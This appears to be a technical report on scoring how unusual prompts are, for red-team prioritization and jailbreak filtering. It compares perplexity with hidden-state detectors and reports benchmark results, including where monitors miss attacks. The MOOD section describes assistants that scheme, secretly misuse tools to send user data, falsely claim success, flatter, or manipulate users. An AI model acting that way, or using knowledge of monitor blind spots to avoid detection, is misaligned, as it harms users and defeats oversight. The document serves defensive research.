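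For each pair, the developer uses the same reference set and computes how much the surface score changes and how much the internal score changes at every layer. The typical difference between two unrelated prompts is a useful comparison. For example, if unrelated prompts differ by 10 on the internal score, and rewording a prompt changes its score by 8 while changing its meaning changes it by 1, then the score mostly depends on the wording.

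The developer should also measure the distance between the two hidden states directly, because an internal score could stay the same even though the state had moved a long way. For example, states at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both a distance of 3 from a mean at (0, 0).

With 32 layers to choose from, one may do well by chance, so the developer should choose a layer using half of the pairs and report its results on the other half.

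### Correlation within each source

The next step is to compute the rank correlation between the two scores on a larger set of prompts, separately for each source as well as overall. In this invented example, four prompts are chat questions and four are error logs:

| Prompt | Source | Surface score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat | 21 | 52 |
| 2 | Chat | 22 | 54 |
| 3 | Chat | 23 | 51 |
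| 4 | Chat | 24 | 53 |
| 5 | Error log | 41 | 83 |
| 6 | Error log | 42 | 81 |
| 7 | Error log | 43 | 84 |
| 8 | Error log | 44 | 82 |

Among the chat questions, the two scores rank three pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders, so Kendall's correlation is 0. It is also 0 among the error logs. But every error log scores higher than every chat question on both scores, which adds 16 pairs ranked in the same order. For all eight prompts together, Kendall's correlation is (22 − 6) ÷ 28, or 0.57. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores and not just their order, is 0 within each source but 0.99 overall.

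The overall correlation is correct, but it shows only that both scores can tell error logs from chat questions. Among chat questions alone, the surface score is no better than chance at finding those with the most unusual internal scores. Pooling sources can also do the opposite and hide a correlation that exists within every source.

Small samples give unreliable correlations. Even with 400 unrelated prompts from a source, a Kendall correlation between about −0.07 and 0.07 could easily arise by chance.

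### Removing what the text explains

Finally, a regression can estimate how much of the internal score comes from measurable features of the text:

internal score = b₀ + b₁ log(length) + b₂ rarity + b₃ log(perplexity) + remainder

Here rarity is the average rarity of the prompt's tokens, and the b values are those that best predict the internal score. The developer should fit the regression on normal prompts outside the reference set, since prompts in the set tend to score too low. Rarity and perplexity often rise together, so b₂ and b₃ are hard to interpret separately, but this has less effect on the remainder.

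Suppose two prompts both have an internal score of 80, and the regression predicts 79 for the first and 65 for the second. Their remainders are 1 and 15, so only the second prompt is much odder inside the model than its length, rarity and perplexity would suggest.

The developer can then compute the AUROC of the remainder on labelled normal and anomalous prompts. A value near 0.5 suggests that the internal score adds little to the three text measures, while a high value suggests that it adds something, though this could still be a surface cue the regression left out, such as formatting or language. Ideally, each source should supply both normal and anomalous prompts, and the developer should repeat the test on sources not used to fit the regression.

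The regression can also remove too much. If harmful prompts really are longer, subtracting the effect of length removes some useful evidence along with the shortcut. Fomin found a similar problem after removing the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, but rose by 21.4 points on one collection of malicious prompts and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help identify attacks. So it is worth checking whether adding the internal score to the text measures improves detection, as well as testing the remainder alone.

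## Choosing which prompts to test or review first

A red team attacks a system to find its failures before anyone else does. Programs can write far more attack prompts than a red team can run, and models can produce far more replies than people can read. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examined the instructions for earlier exercises, in which people had between 30 minutes and two weeks and automated attackers often had a query limit. So a red team has to choose which prompts to try first, and it wants those most likely to reveal new failures.

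Unusualness scores are attractive here because the team can compute them before anyone judges a reply. Even for an internal score, the target model only has to read the prompt, which usually takes less computation than writing a long reply.

### Surprise adequacy

Software testers worked on a version of this problem before chat models existed. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed scoring each test input by how much a network's activations on it differ from its activations on the training data. They expected networks to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and tested the idea on image classifiers and self-driving systems.

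The method records an activation trace, which is the list of activations that an input produces, usually in one layer. In the likelihood form, it centres a small bell curve K on the trace hᵢ of each training input. The surprise of a new trace h is

surprise = −log [average of K(h − hᵢ) over the training inputs]

This closely resembles the internal scores described earlier, but it uses thousands of small bell curves instead of one large one. A trace that falls between two clusters therefore gets a high score even if it is close to the overall mean.

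The distance form uses the classes that a classifier chooses between:

surprise = a ÷ b

Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the predicted class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. If a is 6 and b is 8, the surprise is 0.75. If the other classes are much further away and b is 60, it is only 0.1. A chat model doesn't sort prompts into classes, so only the likelihood form is easy to apply to it.

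Kim and colleagues wanted a test set to cover the whole range from familiar to very unfamiliar inputs, not just the most surprising ones. They divided the range into equal buckets and measured coverage as the share of buckets that contained at least one input. With five buckets between 0 and 10, for example, inputs scoring 1, 1.5 and 9 fall into two buckets, so coverage is 0.4. The range needs an upper limit because an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a picture of a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs.

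Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) describe several weaknesses of surprise adequacy scores in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*. In one case, choosing a different layer lowered the AUROC for detecting unusual inputs from 0.99 to 0.82. The scores can also change considerably when developers retrain the same model from different random starting weights.

### Simpler scores found more failures

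Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 ways of ranking test inputs. They used three image datasets and a collection of film reviews, and trained 100 models on each. To measure how early a ranking places the inputs that a model gets wrong, they used the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) ÷ (N × M) + 1 ÷ (2N)

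where N is the number of inputs and M is the number of failures. If two of ten inputs fail and the ranking puts them in positions 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4 ÷ 20 + 1 ÷ 20 = 0.85. A random order averages 0.5.

| Ranking | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.735 |
| Surprise, distance form | 0.925 | 0.767 | 0.612 | 0.662 |
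| Surprise, Mahalanobis version | 0.899 | 0.643 | 0.561 | 0.658 |
| Surprise, likelihood form | 0.875 | 0.610 | 0.498 | 0.558 |
| Number of active neurons | 0.386 | 0.413 | 0.486 | 0.265 |

The method in the first row ranks inputs by 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen answer. It beat every form of surprise on all four datasets. It ranked the digits in about a second, while the distance form took more than 17 minutes.

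The last row ranks inputs by how many neurons (single numbers in the network's layers) have an activation above a threshold. On film reviews, this ranking was much worse than random, with an APFD of 0.265. Reversing it would give 1 − 0.265 = 0.735, which equals the best result in the column. So the count was informative, but a tester who assumed that more activity means more failures would have reviewed the wrong inputs first.

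These results show that a team should compare any novelty score with a random order and with an alternative that takes little compute. They don't show that confidence would rank jailbreaks well. Low confidence in a label is a direct sign that the label may be wrong, but a chat model can comply with a harmful request in words to which it assigns high probability.

A recent study of classifiers suggests that combining scores can help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, added a score for how close an input is to another class to a score for how far it is from training examples of the predicted class. The first finds borderline inputs, and the second finds strange inputs that the classifier labels with confidence. Their combination had the highest APFD in 14 of 18 tests, six of which used text. On ordinary news articles the gain was small, at 0.863 compared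 with 0.851 for low confidence. (Both parts of the combination come from the network's internal features, so this is not a test of surface scores.)

The surprise rankings in that study often performed about as well as random ordering, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Li, Chen and colleagues ranked inputs by how many new surprise buckets they filled rather than by surprise itself. Weiss and Tonella had found that this works worse than ranking by surprise. On digits, it lowered the APFD to about 0.65.

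### Counting active neurons in language models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied neuron counts to four language models, with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They ruled out surprise scores because these would require running each model on all its training data. (An internal score avoids this by using a small reference set.)

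Their main measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one prompt in a test set activates above a threshold. They measured it at the last token of each prompt. It worked best in the attention layers, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. They started with 1,500 ordinary instructions and added either 500 paraphrases of those instructions or 500 jailbreaks. The paraphrases raised coverage in these layers by an average of 3.2%, and the jailbreaks by 15.2%.

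Zhou and colleagues then trained a small classifier to detect jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each attention layer. It learned from 2,500 ordinary instructions and 2,500 jailbreaks, so it is a probe and not an unsupervised score. The table shows the share of prompts that it and two perplexity filters classified correctly on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Prompts | Neuron-count probe | Whole-prompt perplexity | Windowed perplexity |
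|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 95.6% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| Harmless factual questions | 91.4% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| GCG suffix attacks | 86.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| JailBreakV template attacks | 97.0% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| DeepInception attacks | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Masterkey attacks | 93.5% | 0% | 0% |

The perplexity filters caught most of the suffix attacks but very few of the others, which rely on fluent templates and instructions. The probe caught both kinds, although the researchers had left suffix attacks out of its training data. But it raised more false alarms, especially on factual questions.

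Windowed perplexity sometimes performed much worse than whole-prompt perplexity. With OPT-125M, the smallest model, the windowed filter caught 5% of the suffix attacks, while the whole-prompt filter caught 67%. Jain and colleagues had found the windowed filter at least as good, so which filter works better seems to depend on the scoring model and the threshold.

### From detecting attacks to choosing tests

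Coverage describes a whole test set, so testers can rank individual prompts by how much coverage each one would add. Zhou and colleagues prioritized any prompt that added more than the average paraphrase did. On Llama-2, this rule prioritized 97.8% of 500 jailbreaks and correctly treated 83.4% of 500 paraphrases as redundant, for an average accuracy of 90.6%. The average accuracy was 84.6% on OPT-125M and 83.6% on Pythia-12B.

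This test was easier than a red team's real task. The paraphrases restated instructions already in the set, while the jailbreaks came from a different dataset and used distinctive templates. The rule could have succeeded by detecting those templates, which are a surface cue that matched pairs are meant to rule out. The test also didn't measure whether the rule could distinguish jailbreaks that work from those that fail.

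Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller but more relevant experiment, in which GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreaks over five rounds. One version continued from the rewrites that added the most coverage, and the other continued from random rewrites. By the fifth round, the coverage-guided version had reached 32 successful jailbreaks and the random version 12. So choosing prompts for their novelty inside the model may help a team find failures. But the experiment used one model and very few starting prompts, and it didn't include a version that chose rewrites by perplexity or length.

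Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, identify a serious problem with neuron coverage. They started with a set of harmful requests and measured how much coverage rose when they added other prompts. The table gives average increases across three chat models, using the SorryBench collection of harmful requests:

| Prompts added | Five neuron measures | RACC |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 7.8% | 1.7% |
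| More harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Harmless instructions | 21.6% | 0.8% |

When added to a set of harmful prompts, harmless instructions raised the neuron measures more than twice as much as successful jailbreaks did. Zhou and colleagues started with harmless prompts and added jailbreaks. Together, the two results suggest that neuron coverage rises when a test set gains a kind of prompt it lacked, whether or not that kind is dangerous.

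RACC, Wei and colleagues' method, avoids most of this problem by ignoring most of the model's activity. It finds the 64 directions in which the hidden states of 100 harmful requests vary most, then measures how widely a test set covers those directions and their combinations. The method needs harmful examples, and it may overlook a failure that involves none of the chosen directions. It is more clearly useful for excluding harmless prompts than for finding the best attacks, since jailbreaks raised its coverage score only slightly more than ordinary harmful requests did.

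### Ranking with both scores

No published study appears to have ranked the same red-team prompts by both a surface score and an internal score, then compared the failures found with each ranking. Zhou and colleagues compared neuron counts with perplexity only for detecting jailbreaks, and Wei and colleagues compared RACC with other measures of neuron activity.

Thee Ho used both kinds of information in a small project for the Athena mentorship programme, but to predict models' answers to yes/no questions about their opinions. Ho based each prediction on the model's answers to the most similar stored questions. This worked well on ordinary questions when Ho measured similarity with text embeddings from a separate model. When Ho added "Hitler mode:" to the start of every question, the average similarity to the nearest stored question fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7, and the predictions became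 poor. They improved when Ho also stored questions with the prefix and compared activations from the model's first layer. This suggests that a model's answer is harder to predict when the prompt is unlike any tested earlier, which is a reason to test the prompt but not evidence that the model will fail on it.

An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Each prompt has a percentile rank on each score, so 99 means that it is more unusual than 99% of the reference set:

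| Prompt | Surface | Internal | Sum | Internal minus surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with an adversarial suffix | 99 | 95 | 194 | −4 |
| Misspelled question | 90 | 20 | 110 | −70 |
| Fluent role-play | 30 | 92 | 122 | 62 |
| Legal text | 60 | 35 | 95 | −25 |
| Ordinary question | 20 | 15 | 35 | −5 |

A team with time for only two or three prompts would choose these:

| Ranked by | First two | Third |
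|---|---|---|
| Surface score | Suffix, misspelled question | Legal text |
| Internal score | Suffix, role-play | Legal text |
| Sum | Suffix, role-play | Misspelled question |
| Internal minus surface | Role-play, suffix | Ordinary question |

With a budget of two prompts, only the surface score misses the role-play prompt. The other three methods select the same pair, so the example can't show which of them is best. With a budget of three, all four methods select different sets.

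Sorting by the difference between internal and surface ranks puts the role-play prompt first because that prompt is far more unusual inside the model than in its text. But the difference is a poor guide to the rest of the list. The suffix prompt ranks very high on both measures and the ordinary question ranks very low on both. Because each prompt's two ranks are nearly equal, the suffix prompt lands just ahead of the ordinary question. If its internal rank were 93 instead of 95, it would fall behind.

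The sum, which Ren and colleagues used to predict the quality of a model's output, never ranks a prompt above one that is more unusual on both scores. But a team using it can miss a prompt that is extreme on only one score. For example, a prompt with ranks of 70 and 70 would rank above the role-play prompt, 140 to 122. A team that wants both kinds of unusual prompt can instead alternate between the two lists, each time taking the highest prompt it hasn't already chosen.

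The best choice also depends on what the team already knows. If a perplexity filter blocks unreadable suffixes before they reach the model, testing another prompt with such a suffix may reveal little. The team could set aside the prompts that the filter blocks and rank the rest by their internal scores.

### Novelty is not failure

Past results are a more direct guide to which prompts will make a model fail than either measure of unusualness, since a prompt can score high on both without causing a failure. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to choose from a fixed library of attacks when the number of attempts is limited. Past success rates gave a good starting order, and information about the request helped match it with a suitable attack. When the target model or its defences changed, feedback from new attempts corrected the order. Unusualness scores may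 be most useful for prompts unlike any in a team's records, because past success rates are a poor guide to those.

An unusual prompt might also cause the grader to judge the reply incorrectly. Many automated red teams use another model as the grader. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that an attacking program may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of the target's. A person should therefore check at least some of the reported failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts audit a sample of these failures to estimate the false positive rate. It also reports novelty separately from the number of confirmed failures, so that a program can't appear successful just by producing strange prompts.

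### Avoiding near-duplicates

The highest-ranked prompts may be minor variations on one another. If an attack program produces 200 versions of one suffix, they may fill the first 200 places, and testing them all could reveal only one weakness. APFD doesn't penalise this, because it counts every failing input as a separate fault.

A simple remedy is to go down the ranking from the top and skip any prompt whose hidden state is too close to that of one already chosen. The team stops when it has as many prompts as it can test or review. It could also compare text embeddings instead of hidden states, or group the prompts into clusters and take the highest-ranked prompt from each.

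Two very different prompts can have the same score, so comparing scores alone is not enough. Kim and colleagues' buckets have this weakness, and they also give the most familiar inputs as much weight as the strangest ones. This may be why ranking by new buckets did so much worse than ranking by surprise.

Some methods for choosing a diverse set are slow because they compare every remaining input with every chosen one. In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) left one such method out of their tests of image classifiers. They cite an earlier comparison in which the method took 80 times as long as the distance form of surprise adequacy, which is itself slow.

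### Keeping part of the budget for a random sample

If a team tests only highly ranked prompts, it never learns what the ranking missed. Suppose it has 10,000 prompts and can test 500. It tests the 400 highest-ranked prompts and a random 100 of the other 9,600. If 60 of the 400 and 2 of the random 100 fail, the failure rate is 15% at the top of the list and about 2% in the rest.

The ranking has concentrated the failures well, but a 2% failure rate among the other 9,600 prompts would mean about 192 more failures. The team would then have found 60 of about 252 failures, or 24%, and most of the failures are probably still in the prompts it didn't test. This estimate is rough, because two failures in a random sample of 100 are consistent with about 20 to 680 failures among the 9,600. Even if none of the 100 had failed, there could still be as many as 280.

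A sample can also help a team decide where to get its prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a few hundred prompts from each of two models to forecast which model would produce the most effective attack for a fixed amount of computation. For example, a team might have to choose between 50,000 prompts from one model and 5,000 from another that needs more computation per prompt.

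A team can find out which score works best on its own model by testing every prompt in a smaller collection and checking how many failures each ranking would have found. Suppose 40 of 2,000 prompts fail and the team can normally test 100. On average, 100 random prompts would include two failures. If the 100 prompts with the highest internal scores include 25 failures and the 100 with the highest surface scores include 10, the internal score is the better guide for that collection. But if those 25 failures share one cause and the 10 have six different causes, the team would learn about more problems by using the surface score.

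## Filtering prompts with one score or both

A red team can pick the strangest prompts from a list, but a filter has to classify each prompt as it arrives. It therefore needs a threshold, and the developer has to tolerate the resulting false alarms. Many developers already run a guard model, so an unusualness score is mainly useful if it catches prompts that the guard model misses.

### Testing on failures the guard model has never seen

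Existing guard models are poor subjects for this test because their developers trained them on vast safety datasets that cover most known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately limited set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which appeared in May 2026, tests these models on seven kinds of failure that they kept out of the training set.

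Four of the seven have unusual prompts:

- In the jailbreaks, the assistant complies with a disguised harmful request.
- In the missing-tool conversations, the assistant claims success after a software tool returns an error, or pretends to have a tool that doesn't exist.
- In the hidden-tool conversations, the assistant secretly uses a tool for something the user didn't request, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger.
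- In the insecure-code conversations, the assistant writes code with security holes.

The other three have ordinary prompts and unusual replies. The assistant plots against the user in its written reasoning (scheming), flatters the user extravagantly (sycophancy), or nudges the user towards choices that harm the user (controlling). A filter that checks only prompts could not catch these, because the prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. All the detectors in MOOD take the whole conversation as input.

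Feng and colleagues tested four kinds of out-of-distribution detector. One takes the highest score from five guard models. Another uses perplexity, and a third uses the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last hidden state. The fourth asks an instruction-following model how certain it is that the conversation is acceptable.

To add an unusualness score to the guard model's score, they used a weighted sum:

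total = guard score + λ × unusualness score

They chose the largest λ that did not lower detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they used none of the seven new failures to choose it. To combine perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, they put the two on a common scale and averaged them. The threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors built on the model Gemma 2 9B:

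| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
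| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding both scores raised average recall from about 39% to about 45%. That average includes the familiar conversations, where recall had little room to improve. On the seven new failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

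The other two detectors had less effect. Taking the highest of five guard scores lowered the average to 37.1%, because the five models' outputs were highly correlated. Adding the instruction-following model's uncertainty raised the average to 41.2%.

### Where every detector did badly

No method in the study reached 20% on the tool-use or insecure-code conversations. Feng and colleagues say perplexity fails on tool use because only a few tokens in these conversations are odd, and the rest dilute their effect on the score.

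Mahalanobis distance used only the last token, so dilution doesn't explain its failure. The weighted sum may be part of the reason, because a conversation with a large distance can still go unflagged if the guard model is very confident that it is safe. But distance was enough to flag nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations, so these harmful conversations were probably much closer to the reference set than the harmless Swahili ones were.

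Adding perplexity to Mahalanobis distance also reduced detection of hidden tool use, from 8.5% to 2.2%, which is below the guard model's 2.8%. Averaging a useful score with an uninformative one weakens the useful score.

Training on related failures helped far more with some of these sets. A guard model trained on the other six kinds of failure caught 40.7% of hidden tool use and 81.6% of scheming, partly because the two tool-use sets resemble each other. The same approach caught 61.2% of jailbreaks, less than the 70.0% from adding both unusualness scores, and only 1.9% of the insecure code.

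### Are two scores better than one?

Jailbreaks are the set that matters most for filtering prompts. The answer there depends on the underlying model:

| Model | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.4% | 42.9% | 36.7% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.5% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.4% | 24.2% | 26.9% | 35.9% |
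| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 35.5% | 44.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.0% | 50.5% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

Either score alone helps on every model. Using both beats the better single score on four of the six models, by 0.9 to 9 percentage points. On Gemma 2 27B, using both does much worse than using Mahalanobis distance alone, possibly because the rule for choosing λ allowed only a tiny weight for any score that included perplexity.

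The best choice also changes with the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, when the researchers let the monitors flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model averaged 56.3% across the eight sets with Mahalanobis distance alone added and 50.2% with both scores. At 0.5%, perplexity was the most useful addition, though all combinations were within about a point of each other.

The benefit of Mahalanobis distance also depended on the hidden states used to compute it. Using the guard model's last token raised average recall by 6 points. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens, taking their highest values over all tokens, or using the original model before safety training raised it by between 0.5 and 1.8 points. The largest gain came from a model that had already learned to judge safety, so it is weaker evidence about the hidden states of an ordinary chat model.

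### Either, both, or one after the other

A developer can combine two scores in a weighted sum. They can also give each score its own threshold and flag a prompt if either score is above its threshold, or only if both are. A third option is to run a check that takes little compute on every prompt, and one that takes more only on the prompts that the first check flags.

Suppose a text check and an internal check each catch 40% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the last row of the table below, the text check runs first with a looser threshold, at which it catches 60% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless prompts. The results depend on whether the checks make independent errors or tend to flag the same prompts:

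| Rule | Independent: attacks caught | Independent: harmless prompts flagged | Same prompts: attacks caught | Same prompts: harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either is high | 64% | 1.99% | 40% | 1% |
| Flag if both are high | 16% | 0.01% | 40% | 1% |
| Loose text check, then internal check | 24% | 0.1% | 40% | 1% |

Flagging a prompt on either score catches more attacks than using one score alone, but raises more false alarms. Requiring both scores raises fewer false alarms but catches fewer attacks. If the two checks always flag the same prompts, both rules give the same result as one check alone, which is roughly what happened with the five correlated guard models.

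The "either" rule is less effective than it looks because it produces nearly twice as many false alarms as a single check. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, a developer would have to tighten both thresholds, and each check would then catch less than 40%.

Results from Tehabsim and colleagues allow a rough estimate with real detectors. On Llama-3, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of real users' harmless prompts, a probe on the hidden states caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across twelve families. It caught none of the attacks in one suffix family, but windowed perplexity caught all of them. Flagging prompts on either score would raise the average by at least 8.3 percentage points, to 49.9% or more. The two detectors flagged 0.4% and 1.0% of harmless prompts in the test, so together they would flag at most 1.4%. A looser threshold might also have raised the probe's average, but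 the probe still caught none of that suffix family with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

Putting a text check first saves computation, but any attack it lets through never reaches the second check. A perplexity check would let most fluent jailbreaks through, as happened in the audit where a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records.

The saving in computation may also be small. Reading hidden states adds little computation when the protected model has to process the prompt anyway. A Mahalanobis distance over 4,096 numbers takes about 17 million multiplications, and a detector that uses only the last token calculates it once per prompt. Calculating perplexity with a separate model such as GPT-2 requires running that model over the whole prompt.

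### A hundred attacks in a million prompts

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter has 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

- It catches 0.45 × 100 = 45 attacks and misses 55.
- It flags 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless prompts.

Only one in about 223 flagged prompts is an attack. For half of them to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 200, to about 0.0045%.

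Blocking every flagged prompt would therefore reject 9,999 ordinary prompts to stop 45 attacks. A filter with these error rates is more useful for choosing which prompts to check more closely. If a slower classifier also flagged 40 of the 45 attacks and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, 40 of the 140 remaining prompts would be attacks.

### Harmless prompts from an unfamiliar source

The calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays at 1%, but it may change when the traffic does. Suppose 10,000 of the million prompts are harmless messages in Swahili. Feng and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 98.4% on Swahili with Mahalanobis distance. At that rate, these messages would add 9,840 false alarms, about as many as the rest of the traffic produces. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference set lowered the rate to 7.6%, which would mean 760 false alarms instead.

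The repair takes only 20 examples, and recall on unsafe conversations held steady, but none of those conversations were in Swahili. The examples may also have made harmful Swahili conversations look normal, which the study doesn't test. A developer also has to notice the problem before fixing it, and the next unfamiliar language or file format may need its own examples.

Perplexity was much less sensitive to the change of language, but a monitor that combined it with Mahalanobis distance still flagged 97.8% of the Swahili conversations.

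Replacing some of a detector's malicious reference examples with one kind of attack can make it worse at detecting other kinds. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector that compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. They replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling one family of suffix attacks, then reset the threshold each time to allow 5% false positives. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

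*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses flagged prompts to update the guard model itself. The guard, built on GPT-2, measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one. If both distances are large, the prompt triggers a small round of retraining. The guard typically needed two updates to reach its best defence against a new kind of attack.

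The detector recognised 95.5% of jailbreaks of unseen kinds, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It had been trained with other jailbreaks as examples of unusual prompts, not on normal text alone. The 96.8% depends on how common jailbreaks were in the test. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, the false positive rate was about 3.2%. At that rate, with 100 attacks in a million prompts, nearly all the flagged prompts would be harmless, and the guard would need correct labels for them before it could safely learn from them.

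### Fixed thresholds on new traffic

A threshold set on curated prompts can make a detector look much better than it will be in use. Tehabsim and colleagues' layer-by-layer detector caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 with a threshold set on curated instructions, but that threshold flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts instead of the intended 5%. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered average detection to 57.0%, and to 12.5% when the target was to flag only 1% of harmless prompts.

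At the 1% target, the best result for any internal detector across the four models was the probe's 41.6% on Llama-3. Windowed perplexity averaged between 8.5% and 17.1%.

*SALLIE* shows a similar drift in false alarms at a stricter target. For each prompt, the detector finds the most similar hidden states in a labelled collection and computes the share that came from attacks. It averages this share over a range of layers. It is therefore a supervised method, although it uses distances. The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of harmless prompts in a validation set, then ran the detectors on new text. They tested jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions:

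| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 33% | 99% | 67% |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 32% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 30% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as a judge | 0% | 7% | 1% |

All four detectors with a threshold exceeded the 0.1% target, and the Gemma version exceeded it by a factor of 60. On images, the Phi-3.5 version flagged 11% of harmless inputs. SALLIE took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds on a 1,000-token text, depending on the model. On text, asking GPT-4.1 mini whether the prompt was an attack worked better than any of the hidden-state detectors, but this requires sending every prompt to a second language model and waiting for its answer.

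Ganguly and colleagues built a filter using only safe text, about 40,000 examples from three public collections. Three embedding models turn each prompt into vectors, and the filter measures how well those vectors fit among those of the safe examples. The result resembles an internal score, but the filter doesn't read the protected model's hidden states. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the better of their two versions on each test set flagged 2.0% of safe prompts for one collection of offensive posts, 15.8% for AdvBench, 45.4% for JailbreakBench and 58.5% for HarmBench. The last three are collections of harmful requests, many of which read like ordinary instructions.

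They also report steady detection of harmful text in more than a dozen languages. But the safe prompts in their tests came from the same three collections as the reference set, not from safe text in each language. So the filter could have succeeded partly by flagging the language, and the result doesn't show whether it would flag harmless text in Swahili.

Checking a model's output with the filter every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time with 500 prompts and 6% with 5,000.

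### A probe as the first check

The strongest evidence from real traffic comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage system that replaced them, which judges each reply together with its prompt. The new system screens for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

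The cheap first check is the internal one. A linear probe reads the hidden states that Claude produces while it writes a reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small external classifier needs about 8 billion.

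The system ran on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring the traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 flags. Even if the system caught all 100 attacks in that million, 400 of the flags would be mistakes.

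| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is saving compute, not reducing refusals, since the two-stage system without it refused slightly less traffic. In a separate comparison, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

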